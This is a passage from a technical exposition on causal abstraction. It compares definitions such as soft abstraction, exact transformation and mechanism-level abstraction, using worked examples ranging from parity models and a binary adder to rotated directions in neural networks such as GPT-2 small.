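| 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | F, T, F | F | F |
| 1, 2 | 1, 4, 5 | F, T, F | F | F |
| 2, 1 | 2, 3, 5 | T, F, F | F | F |
| 2, 2 | 2, 6, 8 | T, T, T | T | T |

The two formulas give different results only when Y₁ and Y₂ are both false, and no outside input can make them both false. The soft restriction sets don't distinguish the formulas either. X₁ + X₂ can be any integer, and each formula can output either true or false, so all three sets contain every state.

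Theorem 1 of Massidda and colleagues generalises this example. Suppose the high-level model allows two different replacements, g and g′, for the mechanism of the same variable. If g and g′ have the same set of possible outputs, and the variable has the same value in the solution under either replacement for all outside inputs, then ω is not unique for any low-level model of which the high-level model is a low soft abstraction.

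The proof swaps two entries of ω. Since ω reaches every admitted high-level intervention, it maps some low-level intervention i to g and another, i′, to g′. Mapping i to g′ and i′ to g instead violates neither condition, because g and g′ have the same solutions and the same soft restriction sets. In the example, i is X₃ ← X₁ + X₂. A suitable i′ is X₃ ← X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, which is even exactly when X₁ and X₂ are both even and so behaves like "and". Low soft abstraction allows both the correct matching of these two interventions and the reversed one.

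### Comparing mechanisms at every state

Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by comparing the outputs of individual mechanisms instead of whole solutions. Their comparison starts from any state x, whether or not the model can reach it, and computes every variable's mechanism once from the values in x and the outside inputs e. All variables change at the same time, so each mechanism uses the old values of its causes. L⁺[i](x, e) is the resulting state after an intervention i, and H⁺ is the same operation in the high-level model.

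Soft abstraction keeps the condition on soft restriction sets and replaces the consistency condition with a requirement for all outside inputs e and all low-level states x:

τ(L⁺[i](x, e)) = H⁺[ω(i)](τ(x), τᵤ(e))

The third example applies this to the ambiguous intervention X₃ ← X₁ + X₂. When both outside inputs are 1, the state (1, 1, 1) is not a solution, since X₂ would have to be 1 · (1 + 1) = 2. One update from this state gives X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2 and X₃ = 1 + 1 = 2, which τ maps to (F, T, T).

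In the high-level model, the corresponding state is (F, F, F) and both outside inputs are F. One update leaves Y₁ false and makes Y₂ true, because "not Y₁" is true. Y₃ uses the old values of Y₁ and Y₂, which are both false, so [Y₁ = Y₂] gives T and "Y₁ and Y₂" gives F. The result with [Y₁ = Y₂] is therefore (F, T, T), which agrees with the low-level model, while the result with "Y₁ and Y₂" is (F, T, F), which does not.

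The new condition makes ω unique in general. Every high-level state is τ(x) for some x, and every high-level input is τᵤ(e) for some e, so the equation determines the output of each mechanism in the intervened high-level model at every state. Two interventions that give all the same outputs produce the same model.

The new condition also implies the old one. If x is the solution of the intervened low-level model, an update leaves it unchanged, so L⁺[i](x, e) = x. The equation then implies that an update of the high-level model leaves τ(x) unchanged, so τ(x) is a high-level solution. This solution is unique because Massidda and colleagues assume acyclic models.

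### Chains inside a group

Massidda and colleagues state that the reverse implication also holds if all admitted interventions are hard, so that soft abstraction and τ-abstraction would then be equivalent. A model that copies a value twice is a counterexample:

X₁ := E₁, A := X₁, B := A

Y₁ := U₁, Y₂ := Y₁

Let Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = B, with A and B forming the group for Y₂. Without interventions, all three low-level variables equal E₁ and both high-level variables equal U₁. Fixing X₁ corresponds to fixing Y₁ at the same value, and fixing A and B corresponds to fixing Y₂ at the value of B. The solutions agree in every case, so the high-level model is a constructive abstraction.

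The one-step outputs do not agree. Suppose the outside input is 0 and the low-level state is (X₁, A, B) = (0, 1, 0).

| Updates | X₁, A, B | After τ | Y₁, Y₂ in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first update, B copies A's previous value, 1, while Y₂ copies Y₁'s previous value, 0. The models agree again after the second update. Soft abstraction requires agreement after one update, so this pair of models doesn't satisfy it even under the empty intervention.

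Appendix A.4 of the paper proves only one direction of the claimed equivalence. Both of its proofs about hard interventions assume that H is a soft abstraction of L and derive that the solutions agree.

The reverse direction holds under further assumptions. Suppose every low-level variable belongs to a group, no variable causes another in its own group, and the models admit all hard interventions on whole groups. We can then find a group's one-step output at a state x by fixing all other groups at their values in x and solving the model. The free group takes the values that one update from x would give it, so if the solutions agree, the one-step outputs must agree too. The argument fails for the chain because A causes B within the same group. Leaving A out of the group wouldn't help, since B would still depend on a variable that τ ignores.

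This restriction matters for neural networks, where a feature may take several layers to compute. Suppose τ reads a high-level variable from layer 8 of a network and its only cause from layer 4, and reads nothing from the layers between. The network computes layer 8 from layer 7. In an arbitrary state, the activations in layer 7 may be unrelated to those in layer 4. Soft abstraction would still require layer 4 to determine the value read from layer 8. Unless that value is the same for all activations in layer 7, the condition fails even if the network computes the feature correctly on every input.

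One can avoid the problem by substituting the intermediate mechanisms into the final one before comparing. In the chain, replacing A with its own mechanism turns B := A into B := X₁, which makes the one-step outputs agree. Interventions on A can still be expressed as changes to the mechanism of B. For example, adding δ to the mechanism of A becomes the soft intervention B ← X₁ + δ. In the network, the substitution treats layers 5 to 8 as a single function, so a change to layer 6 becomes a change to that function.

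*Frameworks for Representing and Learning Abstract Causal Models* (Massidda, 2024) presents a test for linear models that makes the same substitution. It multiplies the coefficients between two groups by (I − W)⁻¹, where W contains the coefficients within the receiving group. This factor adds up the effects along all paths inside the group. In the chain, X₁ affects A and A affects B, each with coefficient 1, so the effect of X₁ on B is 1 · 1 = 1. The test requires a coefficient of 1 from Y₁ to Y₂, which is the coefficient in Y₂ := Y₁.

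### Agreement at states that never occur

Soft abstraction thus rules out a wrong counterpart in one example and a sound abstraction in another, both times because of a state the model never reaches. Whether such states should count is debatable.

The main argument in favour is that a state that never occurs under one intervention may occur when two are combined. In the second example, X₃ ← X₁ + X₂ can be combined with fixing X₂ at 1. If E₁ = 1, then X₁ and X₂ are both odd and X₃ = 2, which is even. A researcher who had matched the sum with "Y₁ and Y₂" would predict an odd number. The second intervention reveals that the two counterparts were never equivalent.

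A mechanism specifies how a variable responds to any values of its causes, including combinations of values that never occur in normal operation. Hard interventions are useful for studying mechanisms because they produce such combinations. Comparing mechanisms directly also lets one test an abstraction from τ alone, without searching for a suitable ω, a practical advantage that Massidda and colleagues emphasise.

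However, the one-step condition can fail for reasons unrelated to what the high-level model represents. In the chain, Y₂ represents the result of copying Y₁, and the low-level model always produces that result. An abstraction should be able to omit details such as how many steps this takes.

The condition can also be impossible to check. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers may be able to test only values that the low-level model itself produces. They therefore define a weaker notion, interchange abstraction, that covers only interventions with values copied from other runs. In the shape-matching network of Geiger and colleagues, the state map is not defined for activations that no input produces. Soft abstraction would require extending the map to all activations, and the outcome of the test could depend on how this was done.

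The two kinds of unreachable state differ in whether the intervention that produces them has a high-level counterpart. In the second example, fixing X₂ at 1 makes X₁ and X₂ both odd, and this intervention corresponds to Y₂ ← F in the high-level model. In the chain, B can output 1 while X₁ stays at 0 only if A is fixed at 1 and the mechanism of B is left in place, and this intervention has no high-level counterpart. A reasonable compromise is to require agreement in exactly the situations that interventions with high-level counterparts can produce.

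To achieve this, ω must also map two interventions performed together to the combination of their separate counterparts. Otherwise, even with more joint interventions admitted, ω could still match the sum with "and" when it occurs alone and with "equals" when it occurs together with X₂ ← 1. Lorenz and Tull suggest this rule as a more natural requirement than preserving order, which follows from it. Under the rule, matching the sum with "and" leads to the wrong prediction above, so the consistency condition excludes that match, while the chain still satisfies the condition.

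The rule also makes the counterpart of a replaced mechanism unique if one can fix all the other groups at will. A researcher sets them to each combination of high-level values and records how the remaining variable responds. For networks, the rule seems a better requirement than one-step agreement because it allows a group to span several layers. However, it requires more tests, since each intervention has to agree in combination with others as well as alone.

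### Composed mechanisms

Two recent accounts compare mechanisms without counting steps. They describe a causal model as a diagram of mechanisms whose outputs feed into one another, and match each high-level mechanism with a whole piece of the low-level diagram.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* defines abstraction by composing, for each high-level variable, the low-level mechanisms that lead from the groups of its causes to its own group. Running the composed mechanism and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ to the causes and then running the high-level mechanism. For the copying chain, the composed mechanism is B := X₁, so the chain satisfies this condition.

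Theorem 3.1 of that paper states that this requirement is equivalent to agreement about the outcomes of all hard interventions, but Lorenz and Tull show that it is stronger. In their counterexample, a variable Z with a constant value determines both X and Y, and the high-level model omits Z. For example, the low-level model could have Z := 1, X := Z and Y := Z, and the high-level model X := 1 and Y := 1. Any hard intervention on X or Y then has the same outcome in both models. But the composed mechanisms for X and Y each contain the mechanism of Z, so combining them uses it twice, whereas the low-level model uses it once.

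If Z were a coin toss, this would change the outcome, because X and Y always match when they copy the same toss but match only half the time when they copy separate tosses. With a constant Z, the outcome is the same either way, but the abstraction still fails the 2025 definition because the diagrams differ. Likewise, the paper's rule for simplifying causal graphs allows one to delete a variable and connect its causes directly to its effects, unless the variable directly affects two others. The rule therefore allows deleting A from the copying chain but not deleting Z.

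Lorenz and Tull call a constructive abstraction a mechanism-level abstraction if its composed mechanisms also fit together correctly, which depends on the groups. The composed mechanism for a high-level variable is made up of the mechanisms of all low-level variables from which a path of arrows leads into its group without passing through the groups of its causes. In a deterministic model, such as a neural network, this collection of low-level variables may not contain a member of another high-level variable's group, while in a probabilistic model no two collections may overlap. The collections for X and Y above are {X, Z} and {Y, Z}, which the deterministic rule allows and the probabilistic rule forbids.

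Mechanism-level abstraction can also fail where one-step agreement holds. Let the low-level model be X := E₁, Y := E₂ and Y′ := X, with Y and Y′ in one group, and let τ keep only Y from that group. In the high-level model, X and Y are unrelated. The one-step outputs agree at every state, because X and Y have the same mechanisms in both models and τ ignores Y′. But this is not a mechanism-level abstraction, because the low-level model has an arrow from X into the group containing Y, although X does not cause Y in the high-level model.

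| Low-level and high-level model | Same solutions without further interventions | Same solutions under all hard interventions on groups | Mechanism-level abstraction | Same one-step outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ := X₁ + X₂, matched with Y₃ := Y₁ and Y₂ | yes | no | no | no |
| Copying chain, X₁ to A to B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Extra copy Y′ that τ ignores | yes | yes | no | yes |

One can establish mechanism-level abstraction from the mechanisms and the groups, without testing interventions separately. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice are mechanism-level. Densely connected neural networks are a likely source of exceptions. Almost every unit in such a network influences every unit in the next layer, so arrows will often lead into a group from units that belong to unrelated high-level variables, even when τ discards their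 influence.

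## Finding the high-level counterpart of a low-level edit

We need a candidate high-level counterpart before we can test it against the consistency condition. Theorem 2 of Massidda and colleagues provides one for any soft abstraction with an alignment, by giving a formula for the new high-level mechanism.

### Translating down, running and translating up

Suppose an edit i changes low-level mechanisms in the group for a high-level variable Y. The new mechanism of Y is

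g(y, u) = τ_Y(Fⁱ(τ⁻¹(y), τᵤ⁻¹(u)))

Here y is a high-level state, u is the high-level outside inputs, Fⁱ contains the group's mechanisms after the edit, and τ_Y computes Y from the group. Many low-level states can translate to the same y, and τ⁻¹(y) is any one of them.

Take the multiplication model, in which T stands for even and F for odd, and add 1 to the mechanism of X₂, so that X₂ := E₂ + 1. Three steps show what Y₂ becomes when U₂ is T:

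1. Translate down by choosing an even integer for E₂, such as 4.
2. Run the edited mechanism, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
3. Translate up. Since 5 is odd, Y₂ is F.

If U₂ is F, one can choose 7, which gives 8 and therefore T. The new mechanism of Y₂ is "not U₂".

The same steps find the counterpart of X₃ ← X₁ + X₂:

| Y₁, Y₂ | Chosen X₁, X₂ | X₁ + X₂ | New Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 1, 1 | 2 | T |
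| F, T | 1, 2 | 3 | F |
| T, F | 2, 1 | 3 | F |
| T, T | 2, 2 | 4 | T |

The last column is the truth table of [Y₁ = Y₂]. The first row rules out the rival formula "Y₁ and Y₂", which low soft abstraction could not exclude.

An edit can change a high-level variable's mechanism only if that variable's group contains an edited low-level variable. Otherwise, the formula returns the old mechanism. The theorem allows groups to overlap, so an edit to one low-level variable can change several high-level mechanisms.

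### A test for whether a counterpart exists

The first calculation would have given the same result with 10 or −6 in place of 4, and the proof of the theorem shows why. If two low-level states have the same translation, the high-level mechanism receives the same arguments for both and returns the same value. Soft abstraction requires this value to equal the translated low-level output for each state, so the two translated outputs must be equal.

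Two low-level states are equivalent if τ maps them to the same high-level state and τᵤ maps their outside inputs to the same high-level inputs. An edit has a high-level counterpart only if equivalent states are still equivalent after the edited mechanisms have run.

No high-level function matches the low-level edit that replaces X₂ := E₂ with X₂ := ⌊E₂/2⌋. An input of 4 gives 2, which is even, while an input of 6 gives 3, which is odd. The high-level model represents both inputs as T because they are even, so a matching function would have to return both T and F for the same input.

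A hard intervention can also lack a high-level counterpart. Suppose two people vote, with V₁ := E₁ and V₂ := E₂, and the high-level model includes only the total, S := U, where U = E₁ + E₂. When U = 1, fixing V₁ at 1 leaves the total at 1 if only the first person was going to vote in favour, but raises it to 2 if only the second was, so U does not determine the new total.

One can exclude such an edit or make the high-level model finer. For halving, it is enough for U₂ to record the remainder of E₂ after division by 4. Halving and rounding down gives an even number when the remainder is 0 or 1 and an odd number when it is 2 or 3, so the counterpart is Y₂ ← [U₂ is 0 or 1]. Y₂ still records only parity.

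Massidda and colleagues suggest that their formula could help assess an abstraction without evaluating every state and input. If the abstraction is already known to hold, one choice of inverse is enough to compute the counterpart, but it is not enough to show that the abstraction holds. For halving, a researcher who always translates T to 4 and F to 5 gets 2 in both cases and concludes that Y₂ is always T, while one who uses 4 and 7 gets 2 and 3 and concludes that nothing has changed. Detecting this conflict requires comparing several low-level states with the same translation, or an argument that covers them all.

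### A binary adder

Massidda and colleagues apply the formula to a circuit that adds two bits:

X₁ := U₁, X₂ := U₂, X₃ := X₁ and X₂, X₄ := X₁ xor X₂

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two arguments is true. X₃ is the high bit of the sum and X₄ the low bit. The high-level model stores the sum as one number:

Y₁ := U₁, Y₂ := U₂, Y₃ := Y₁ + Y₂

The group for Y₃ is {X₃, X₄}, and the state map sets Y₃ = 2X₃ + X₄, with true counted as 1 and false as 0.

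Now fix the low bit X₄ at 1. To translate Y₁ and Y₂ down, one copies their values to X₁ and X₂. The values chosen for X₃ and X₄ are irrelevant because no mechanism in the group reads them. Running the edited mechanisms gives X₃ = X₁ and X₂, which equals the product Y₁Y₂, and X₄ = 1. Translating up gives

Y₃ ← 2Y₁Y₂ + 1

| Y₁, Y₂ | X₃, X₄ before | Y₃ before | X₃, X₄ after | Y₃ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
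| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1 | 3 |

The low-level intervention is hard, but the high-level one is soft because Y₃ still depends on Y₁ and Y₂ through the high bit. The high-level intervention is not a shift, since it adds 1 in the first and last rows and 0 in the others.

### What can become of an edit

The kind of a low-level edit therefore does not determine the kind of its counterpart:

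| Low-level edit | High-level counterpart | Change of kind |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ ← 4 (multiplication) | Y₂ ← T | hard to hard |
| X₄ ← 1 (adder) | Y₃ ← 2Y₁Y₂ + 1 | hard to soft |
| X₂ ← 2E₂ (multiplication) | Y₂ ← T | soft to hard |
| X₃ ← X₁ + X₂ (multiplication) | Y₃ ← [Y₁ = Y₂] | soft to soft |
| X₂ ← E₂ + 2 (multiplication) | empty intervention | soft to no change |
| X₂ ← half of E₂, rounded down (multiplication) | none | soft to nothing |
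| V₁ ← 1 (voting) | none | hard to nothing |

A soft low-level edit has a hard high-level counterpart when the state map discards everything that still varies. If a hard low-level edit fixes only part of what the high-level variable summarises, its counterpart is soft, provided the high-level model can still compute the rest.

Passing the test is not always enough for soft abstraction, whose full definition has two further requirements. One is that interventions add no new causes. Suppose X₃ := X₁ + 2X₂. The parity of X₃ then depends only on X₁, and the high-level mechanism is Y₃ := Y₁. Replacing the low-level mechanism with X₁ + X₂ adds no low-level cause, but its counterpart, Y₃ := [Y₁ = Y₂], makes Y₂ a new cause of Y₃. The stricter definition of a soft intervention would forbid this counterpart.

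The other requirement concerns soft restriction sets. One edit to the adder replaces the low bit with "X₁ or X₂". The new sum is 0, 1, 1 or 3, and the formula gives a definite mechanism for it. But the low-level soft restriction set leaves X₃ free, so its translation includes states with Y₃ = 2, which the new high-level mechanism never outputs. Because the sets disagree, the edit has no counterpart under the definition. The sets agree if we describe the same edit as replacing both bits, with X₃ receiving its old mechanism again. The edited low-level model is the same in both cases, so this failure is due only to how the edit is described. The look-the-same test is the more informative of the two requirements.

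### Editing part of a group twice

Combining edits that each change only part of a group causes a further difficulty. In the adder, the counterpart of X₄ ← 1 is Y₃ ← 2Y₁Y₂ + 1. The counterpart of X₃ ← 0 is Y₃ ← (Y₁ xor Y₂), because only the low bit remains. Performing both low-level interventions fixes both bits, so Y₃ is always 1.

The two high-level soft interventions do not combine to give this result, because each replaces the whole mechanism of Y₃ and so the later one overwrites the earlier one. If the edit to X₃ comes last, the high-level model predicts Y₁ xor Y₂, which is 0 when both inputs are 1. If the edit to X₄ comes last, it predicts 2Y₁Y₂ + 1, which is 3 for the same inputs.

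Each soft counterpart is correct for the unedited model, but it contains a copy of the part that the edit left unchanged, so a second edit to that part makes the copy outdated. The high-level counterpart should instead be a mechanism transformation, which takes Y₃'s current mechanism and changes only the last binary digit of its output. Setting the last digit to 1 and the one before it to 0 then gives an output of 1 in either order.

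### Exact transformation for mechanism transformations

Geiger and colleagues provide a consistency condition for such edits in their Definition 25. It starts with two models, M and M*, and an intervention algebra of mechanism transformations on each, which is a class of operations that combine as hard interventions do. The state map τ and the intervention map ω may be undefined in places, but they must reach every state of M* and every operation in its algebra. The intervention map must also preserve order. M* is an exact transformation of M if, for every operation I on which ω is defined,

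τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

Solve(M) is the set of solutions of M, and M_I is M after the operation I. If τ is undefined on any solution of the edited model, the condition fails. Unlike soft abstraction, the definition compares only solutions, and it takes ω as given. Exact transformations can be composed, so a researcher can change a model's variables and then simplify it.

A change of variables that loses no information is a bijective translation. Its state map pairs the states of the two models one-to-one, and the new mechanisms are

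F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

The three steps are the same as before, with F standing for all the old mechanisms together. Each high-level state now corresponds to only one low-level state, so every edit passes the test. The important question is whether a complicated edit becomes simple in the new variables.

Geiger and colleagues find the edits that become hard interventions by working backwards from a hard intervention on the new variables. They run the old mechanisms, translate the output into the new variables, overwrite the chosen ones with fixed values, and translate back. The resulting edit is a mechanism transformation on the original model because its first step uses the old mechanisms.

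Theorem 30 states that the translated model is an exact transformation of the original for all edits of this form. The proof takes a solution v of the edited model, which the edited mechanisms map to itself. Applying τ to both sides of this equation cancels the final step of translating back, so τ(v) must solve the translated model under the hard intervention. The same argument works in reverse, so the two sets of solutions match.

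### Fixing one digit or one direction

Fixing a decimal digit, as in the earlier example, fits this pattern. Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 999 with the mechanism X := 37A, and translate X into three variables for its hundreds, tens and units digits. Fixing the tens digit at 9 has these effects:

| A | X before | Digits before | Digits after | X after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 148 | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 9, 8 | 198 |
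| 5 | 185 | 1, 8, 5 | 1, 9, 5 | 195 |
| 6 | 222 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 9, 2 | 292 |

For X, this is a partial edit, which adds 50, 10 or 70. For the tens digit, it is a hard intervention.

In neural networks, the usual change of variables is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues give a small network in which two inputs, each 0 or 1, reach the output through two units whose values are rotated by 20°:

Y₁ := 0.94X₁ + 0.34X₂, Y₂ := −0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

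The output Z is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither unit represents one input on its own. Turning the coordinates back gives two new variables, A = 0.94Y₁ − 0.34Y₂ and B = 0.34Y₁ + 0.94Y₂, which equal X₁ and X₂ up to rounding. In these variables, Z is 1 exactly when A + B = 2. Now fix A at 1:

| X₁, X₂ | Y₁, Y₂ before | Y₁, Y₂ after | Z before | Z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
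| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 1.28, 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 0.94, −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

This is a hard intervention on A, after which Z equals X₂, but it is not a hard intervention on either unit, because both still vary with X₂. Fixing a single unit would be less useful because it can give A and B a combination of values that no input produces. For example, if the inputs are 0 and 1, setting Y₁ to 1.28 makes A about 0.88 and B about 1.32.

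Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write this kind of edit as a formula for a large network. For a single direction r of length 1 in the space of activations, fixing the component along r at a value c replaces the activations h with

h + (c − r · h)r

The product r · h is the current component of h along r. The formula replaces it with c and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. In an interchange intervention, c is the component of h along r when the network runs on another input. The general version does the same for several perpendicular directions at once.

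Pîslar and colleagues note that constructive abstraction is not defined for such edits, so the analysis needs two steps. First, an exact transformation rewrites the network in the new coordinates. The high-level algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of the rewritten network.

They used a training procedure to find suitable directions in GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately in a 256-dimensional part of the activations. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between these layers, high-level models that stored a partial sum matched the network on only some interventions. A high-level model that stored only the total matched perfectly at every layer. It matched even before the network had added anything because copying all the information about the three numbers from another run changes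 the answer in the same way as copying their total.

### Bringing in additive edits

Adding a fixed vector δr to the activations resembles the formula above, but the amount added does not depend on h. Repeated additions therefore accumulate, so this edit, like any shift read as a rule, falls outside every intervention algebra and outside Definition 25.

No change of variables can remove this obstacle, because translating an operation into new variables and back preserves the effect of repeating it.

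The consistency equation still makes sense for additions. In the multiplication model, adding an odd number to the mechanism of X₂ corresponds to negating the mechanism of Y₂, and adding an even number corresponds to no change. Combinations also match, since adding 1 and then 3 is the same as adding 4, an even number, and negating twice changes nothing. The definition excludes this correspondence only because neither additions nor negations form an intervention algebra.

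There are at least three ways to handle additive edits. The simplest is to treat each addition as a fixed replacement, to which Definition 25 applies. However, two additions then no longer sum unless the researcher adds the amounts beforehand.

The model can also include an explicit variable for the offset. In the chain where B := A + U₂, the equation becomes B := A + U₂ + D, with D normally 0. Adding 5 to B is then the hard intervention D ← 5. This has the same effect as a fixed replacement of B's equation with B := A + U₂ + 5, unless a hard intervention has already set B, say to 7. In that case D ← 5 has no effect, whereas the fixed replacement makes B depend on A and U₂ again.

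The third option is to relax the definition by dropping the requirement of an intervention algebra. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* does this for its own high-level interventions. It requires only a partial order on each set of interventions and a map ω that preserves it, as Rubenstein and colleagues originally did. For additions, one could define the order so that i precedes j if j adds the same amounts as i and possibly changes further variables. But this order does not relate adding 1 to adding 2, so ω could give them unrelated counterparts. Requiring ω to preserve combinations, as Lorenz and Tull suggest, would relate them. Where additions accumulate, this option seems the best of the three, because it keeps their sums without reinterpreting the edit.

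### Low-rank models

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* describes a class of models in which every hard low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart, which usually keeps part of the old mechanism. In these models, low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. Every arrow runs from a variable to a factor or from a factor to a variable, so one variable causes another exactly when some factor lies between them. Such a causal graph is called low-rank because a table showing which of the n variables cause which others can be built from the connections of fewer than n factors.

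The full model yields two smaller ones. Substituting the factors' mechanisms into those of the variables gives the low-level model, and substituting the variables' mechanisms into those of the factors gives the high-level model. The state map computes each factor from the variables it reads. With simple formulas filled in, an example from the paper becomes

X₄ := 2Z₁, X₆ := Z₂ + U, Z₃ := X₄ + X₆

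In the high-level model, Z₃ := 2Z₁ + Z₂ + U. Fixing X₄ at 10 changes this to Z₃ := 10 + Z₂ + U, so Z₃ no longer depends directly on Z₁. Also fixing X₆ at 3 makes Z₃ equal to 13. Fixing a variable that feeds several factors changes the mechanisms of all of them.

By Theorem 1, the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one, meaning that exact transformation holds for every distribution over the outside inputs. The proof fixes these inputs and works through the factors in causal order. If the two models give a factor's causes the same values, they also give the same values to the variables between those causes and the factor, and therefore to the factor itself.

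The theorem covers hard low-level interventions. It assumes that the causal graph has no loops, whatever the outside inputs are, that these inputs reach the factors only through the variables, and that both models share the inputs. Under these assumptions, the factors and the outside inputs determine the next value of every variable, so the edits pass the look-the-same test. The voting example fails because its high-level model keeps only the sum of the outside inputs.

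The guarantee therefore has a drawback, because the high-level model has fewer variables but no fewer outside inputs. By definition, the model also admits only the interventions that low-level interventions induce, and these may not include a hard intervention on one factor alone. Fixing every variable that a factor is computed from makes that factor constant, but it also changes any other factor computed from one of the same variables.

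The induced interventions are mechanism transformations, but the old high-level mechanism doesn't contain enough information to determine them. Suppose X₄ := 2Z₁ + 1 and X₆ := Z₂ + U − 1. The high-level mechanism is still 2Z₁ + Z₂ + U, but fixing X₄ at 10 now gives 9 + Z₂ + U instead of 10 + Z₂ + U. The high-level counterpart depends on how the computation is divided between X₄ and X₆, so the paper's order on high-level interventions records which low-level variables each one fixes, and at what values.

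### Recovering the factors from data

In practice, the factors are unknown, and recovering them requires stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. The main one is that each factor has anchors, meaning at least one variable that feeds no other factor and at least one that depends on no other factor. With anchors, the causal graph of the variables determines the factors' connections, up to the order of the factors. The method finds this graph from data under standard assumptions, including no unmeasured common causes. The factors' values are harder to determine, because any one-to-one recoding of a factor leaves the low-level model unchanged if the other mechanisms are adjusted to match. If each factor is a linear function of its input variables, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined.

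The researchers tested their learning method on artificial models with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They measured success by the average correlation between true and learned factors, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.83 over 13 settings in which at least one of the mappings between variables and factors was linear. In six of these settings, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, while mixing the true factors by random rotations gave 0.64 to 0.70, so the weakest results were only slightly better than those for mixed factors. When the mappings in both directions were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

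They also trained five small neural networks to classify whether numbers up to one million are divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 units, and the method learned three factors from the 96 activations. On the measure that detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 or 3, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 was much less clear, at 0.32 on the non-linear measure, so the networks may use another strategy for that part of the task.

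These scores show that the learned factors carry information about the concepts, but not that editing a factor changes a network's answer as the high-level model predicts. The paper leaves such steering experiments to future work. The method also requires the number of factors in advance.

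## When a shift in the parts is a shift in the whole

For parity, the high-level counterpart of adding an odd number is a negation. In other systems, the counterpart of a shift is also a shift. Suppose a spring joins two masses of 1 kg and 3 kg that slide without friction along a line, and someone pushes one of them with a force of 6 newtons for one second. The push adds 6 kg·m/s of momentum. The spring exerts equal and opposite forces on the masses, so it can't change their total momentum, and the centre of mass speeds up by 6/4 = 1.5 metres per second whichever mass is pushed. Pushing the light mass makes the pair wobble more, but only the sum of the outside forces affects the motion of the centre of mass.

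A force is a shift because it adds to a mass's velocity while the spring and the earlier velocity still affect it. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* opens with an example of masses joined by springs, and its appendix adds friction. If friction removes 10% of each mass's momentum per time step, a push from three steps earlier contributes 0.9³ ≈ 73% of its original effect. The pushes then combine as a weighted sum, and a shift in the parts still corresponds to a shift in the whole.

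This works only if friction slows both masses at the same rate. The appendix first writes the friction force as a fixed multiple of speed, the same for every mass, but its later formulas require a force that is also proportional to mass. A short push that adds 6 units of momentum sets the light mass moving at 6 metres per second, or the heavy one at 2. If friction depends on speed alone, the pair initially loses momentum three times as fast when the light mass is pushed. Two pushes that add the same total momentum then have different effects on the centre of mass, and a model that contains only the centre of mass can't predict both.

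### Linear models

Consider two variables, the second of which depends on the first, and a high-level variable Z that is their sum:

X₁ := E₁, X₂ := 2X₁ + E₂, Z = X₁ + X₂

If we add 3 to the mechanism of X₁ and 1 to that of X₂, X₁ rises by 3 and X₂ by 2 · 3 + 1 = 7, so Z rises by 10. The state map τ weights both variables equally, but applying the same weights to the shifts would give only 4. The intervention map has to include the effect of X₁ on X₂, so it turns shifts i₁ and i₂ into a shift of 3i₁ + i₂. If the coefficient were 5 instead of 2, τ would be the same, but these shifts would raise Z by 6 · 3 + 1 = 19. The intervention map therefore depends on the low-level mechanisms as well as on τ.

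In any linear model with coefficient matrix K, a vector of shifts a changes the variables by (I − K)⁻¹a, as shown earlier. If τ is a row of weights, Z changes by τ(I − K)⁻¹a, so the weights of ω are τ(I − K)⁻¹. The change in Z doesn't depend on the outside inputs, so every weighted sum in a linear model turns shifts into shifts.

A high-level model usually has to predict something from Z as well. Let the target be Y := X₁ + E₃, and let the high-level model contain only Z and Y, with Z as the cause of Y. If we shift X₁ by 1 and X₂ by −3, X₁ rises by 1 and X₂ falls by 1, so Z stays the same and ω gives a shift of 0. The high-level model predicts no change in Y, but Y rises by 1. No choice of mechanism from Z to Y can fix this, because nothing in the high-level model distinguishes the shifted case from the unshifted one.

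Total cholesterol fails for the same reason. It violates what *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) calls the abstract invariance condition, which requires low-level interventions with the same high-level counterpart to have the same effects. The paper proposes keeping such ambiguous summaries and moving the lost information into the outside inputs of the high-level model. The model then remains well defined, but part of the intervention's effect becomes unexplained variation.

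A linear model avoids the loss only if Z weights the parts in the same proportions as the mechanism of Y. If Y := 5X₁ + 5X₂ + E₃, then setting Z = X₁ + X₂ gives Y := 5Z + E₃, and every pair of shifts that leaves Z unchanged also leaves Y unchanged. For Y := X₁ + E₃, the right summary is X₁ alone, and ω ignores shifts of X₂. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for abstraction between linear models, and this condition also relates the models' coefficients to τ.

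### Parity and thresholds

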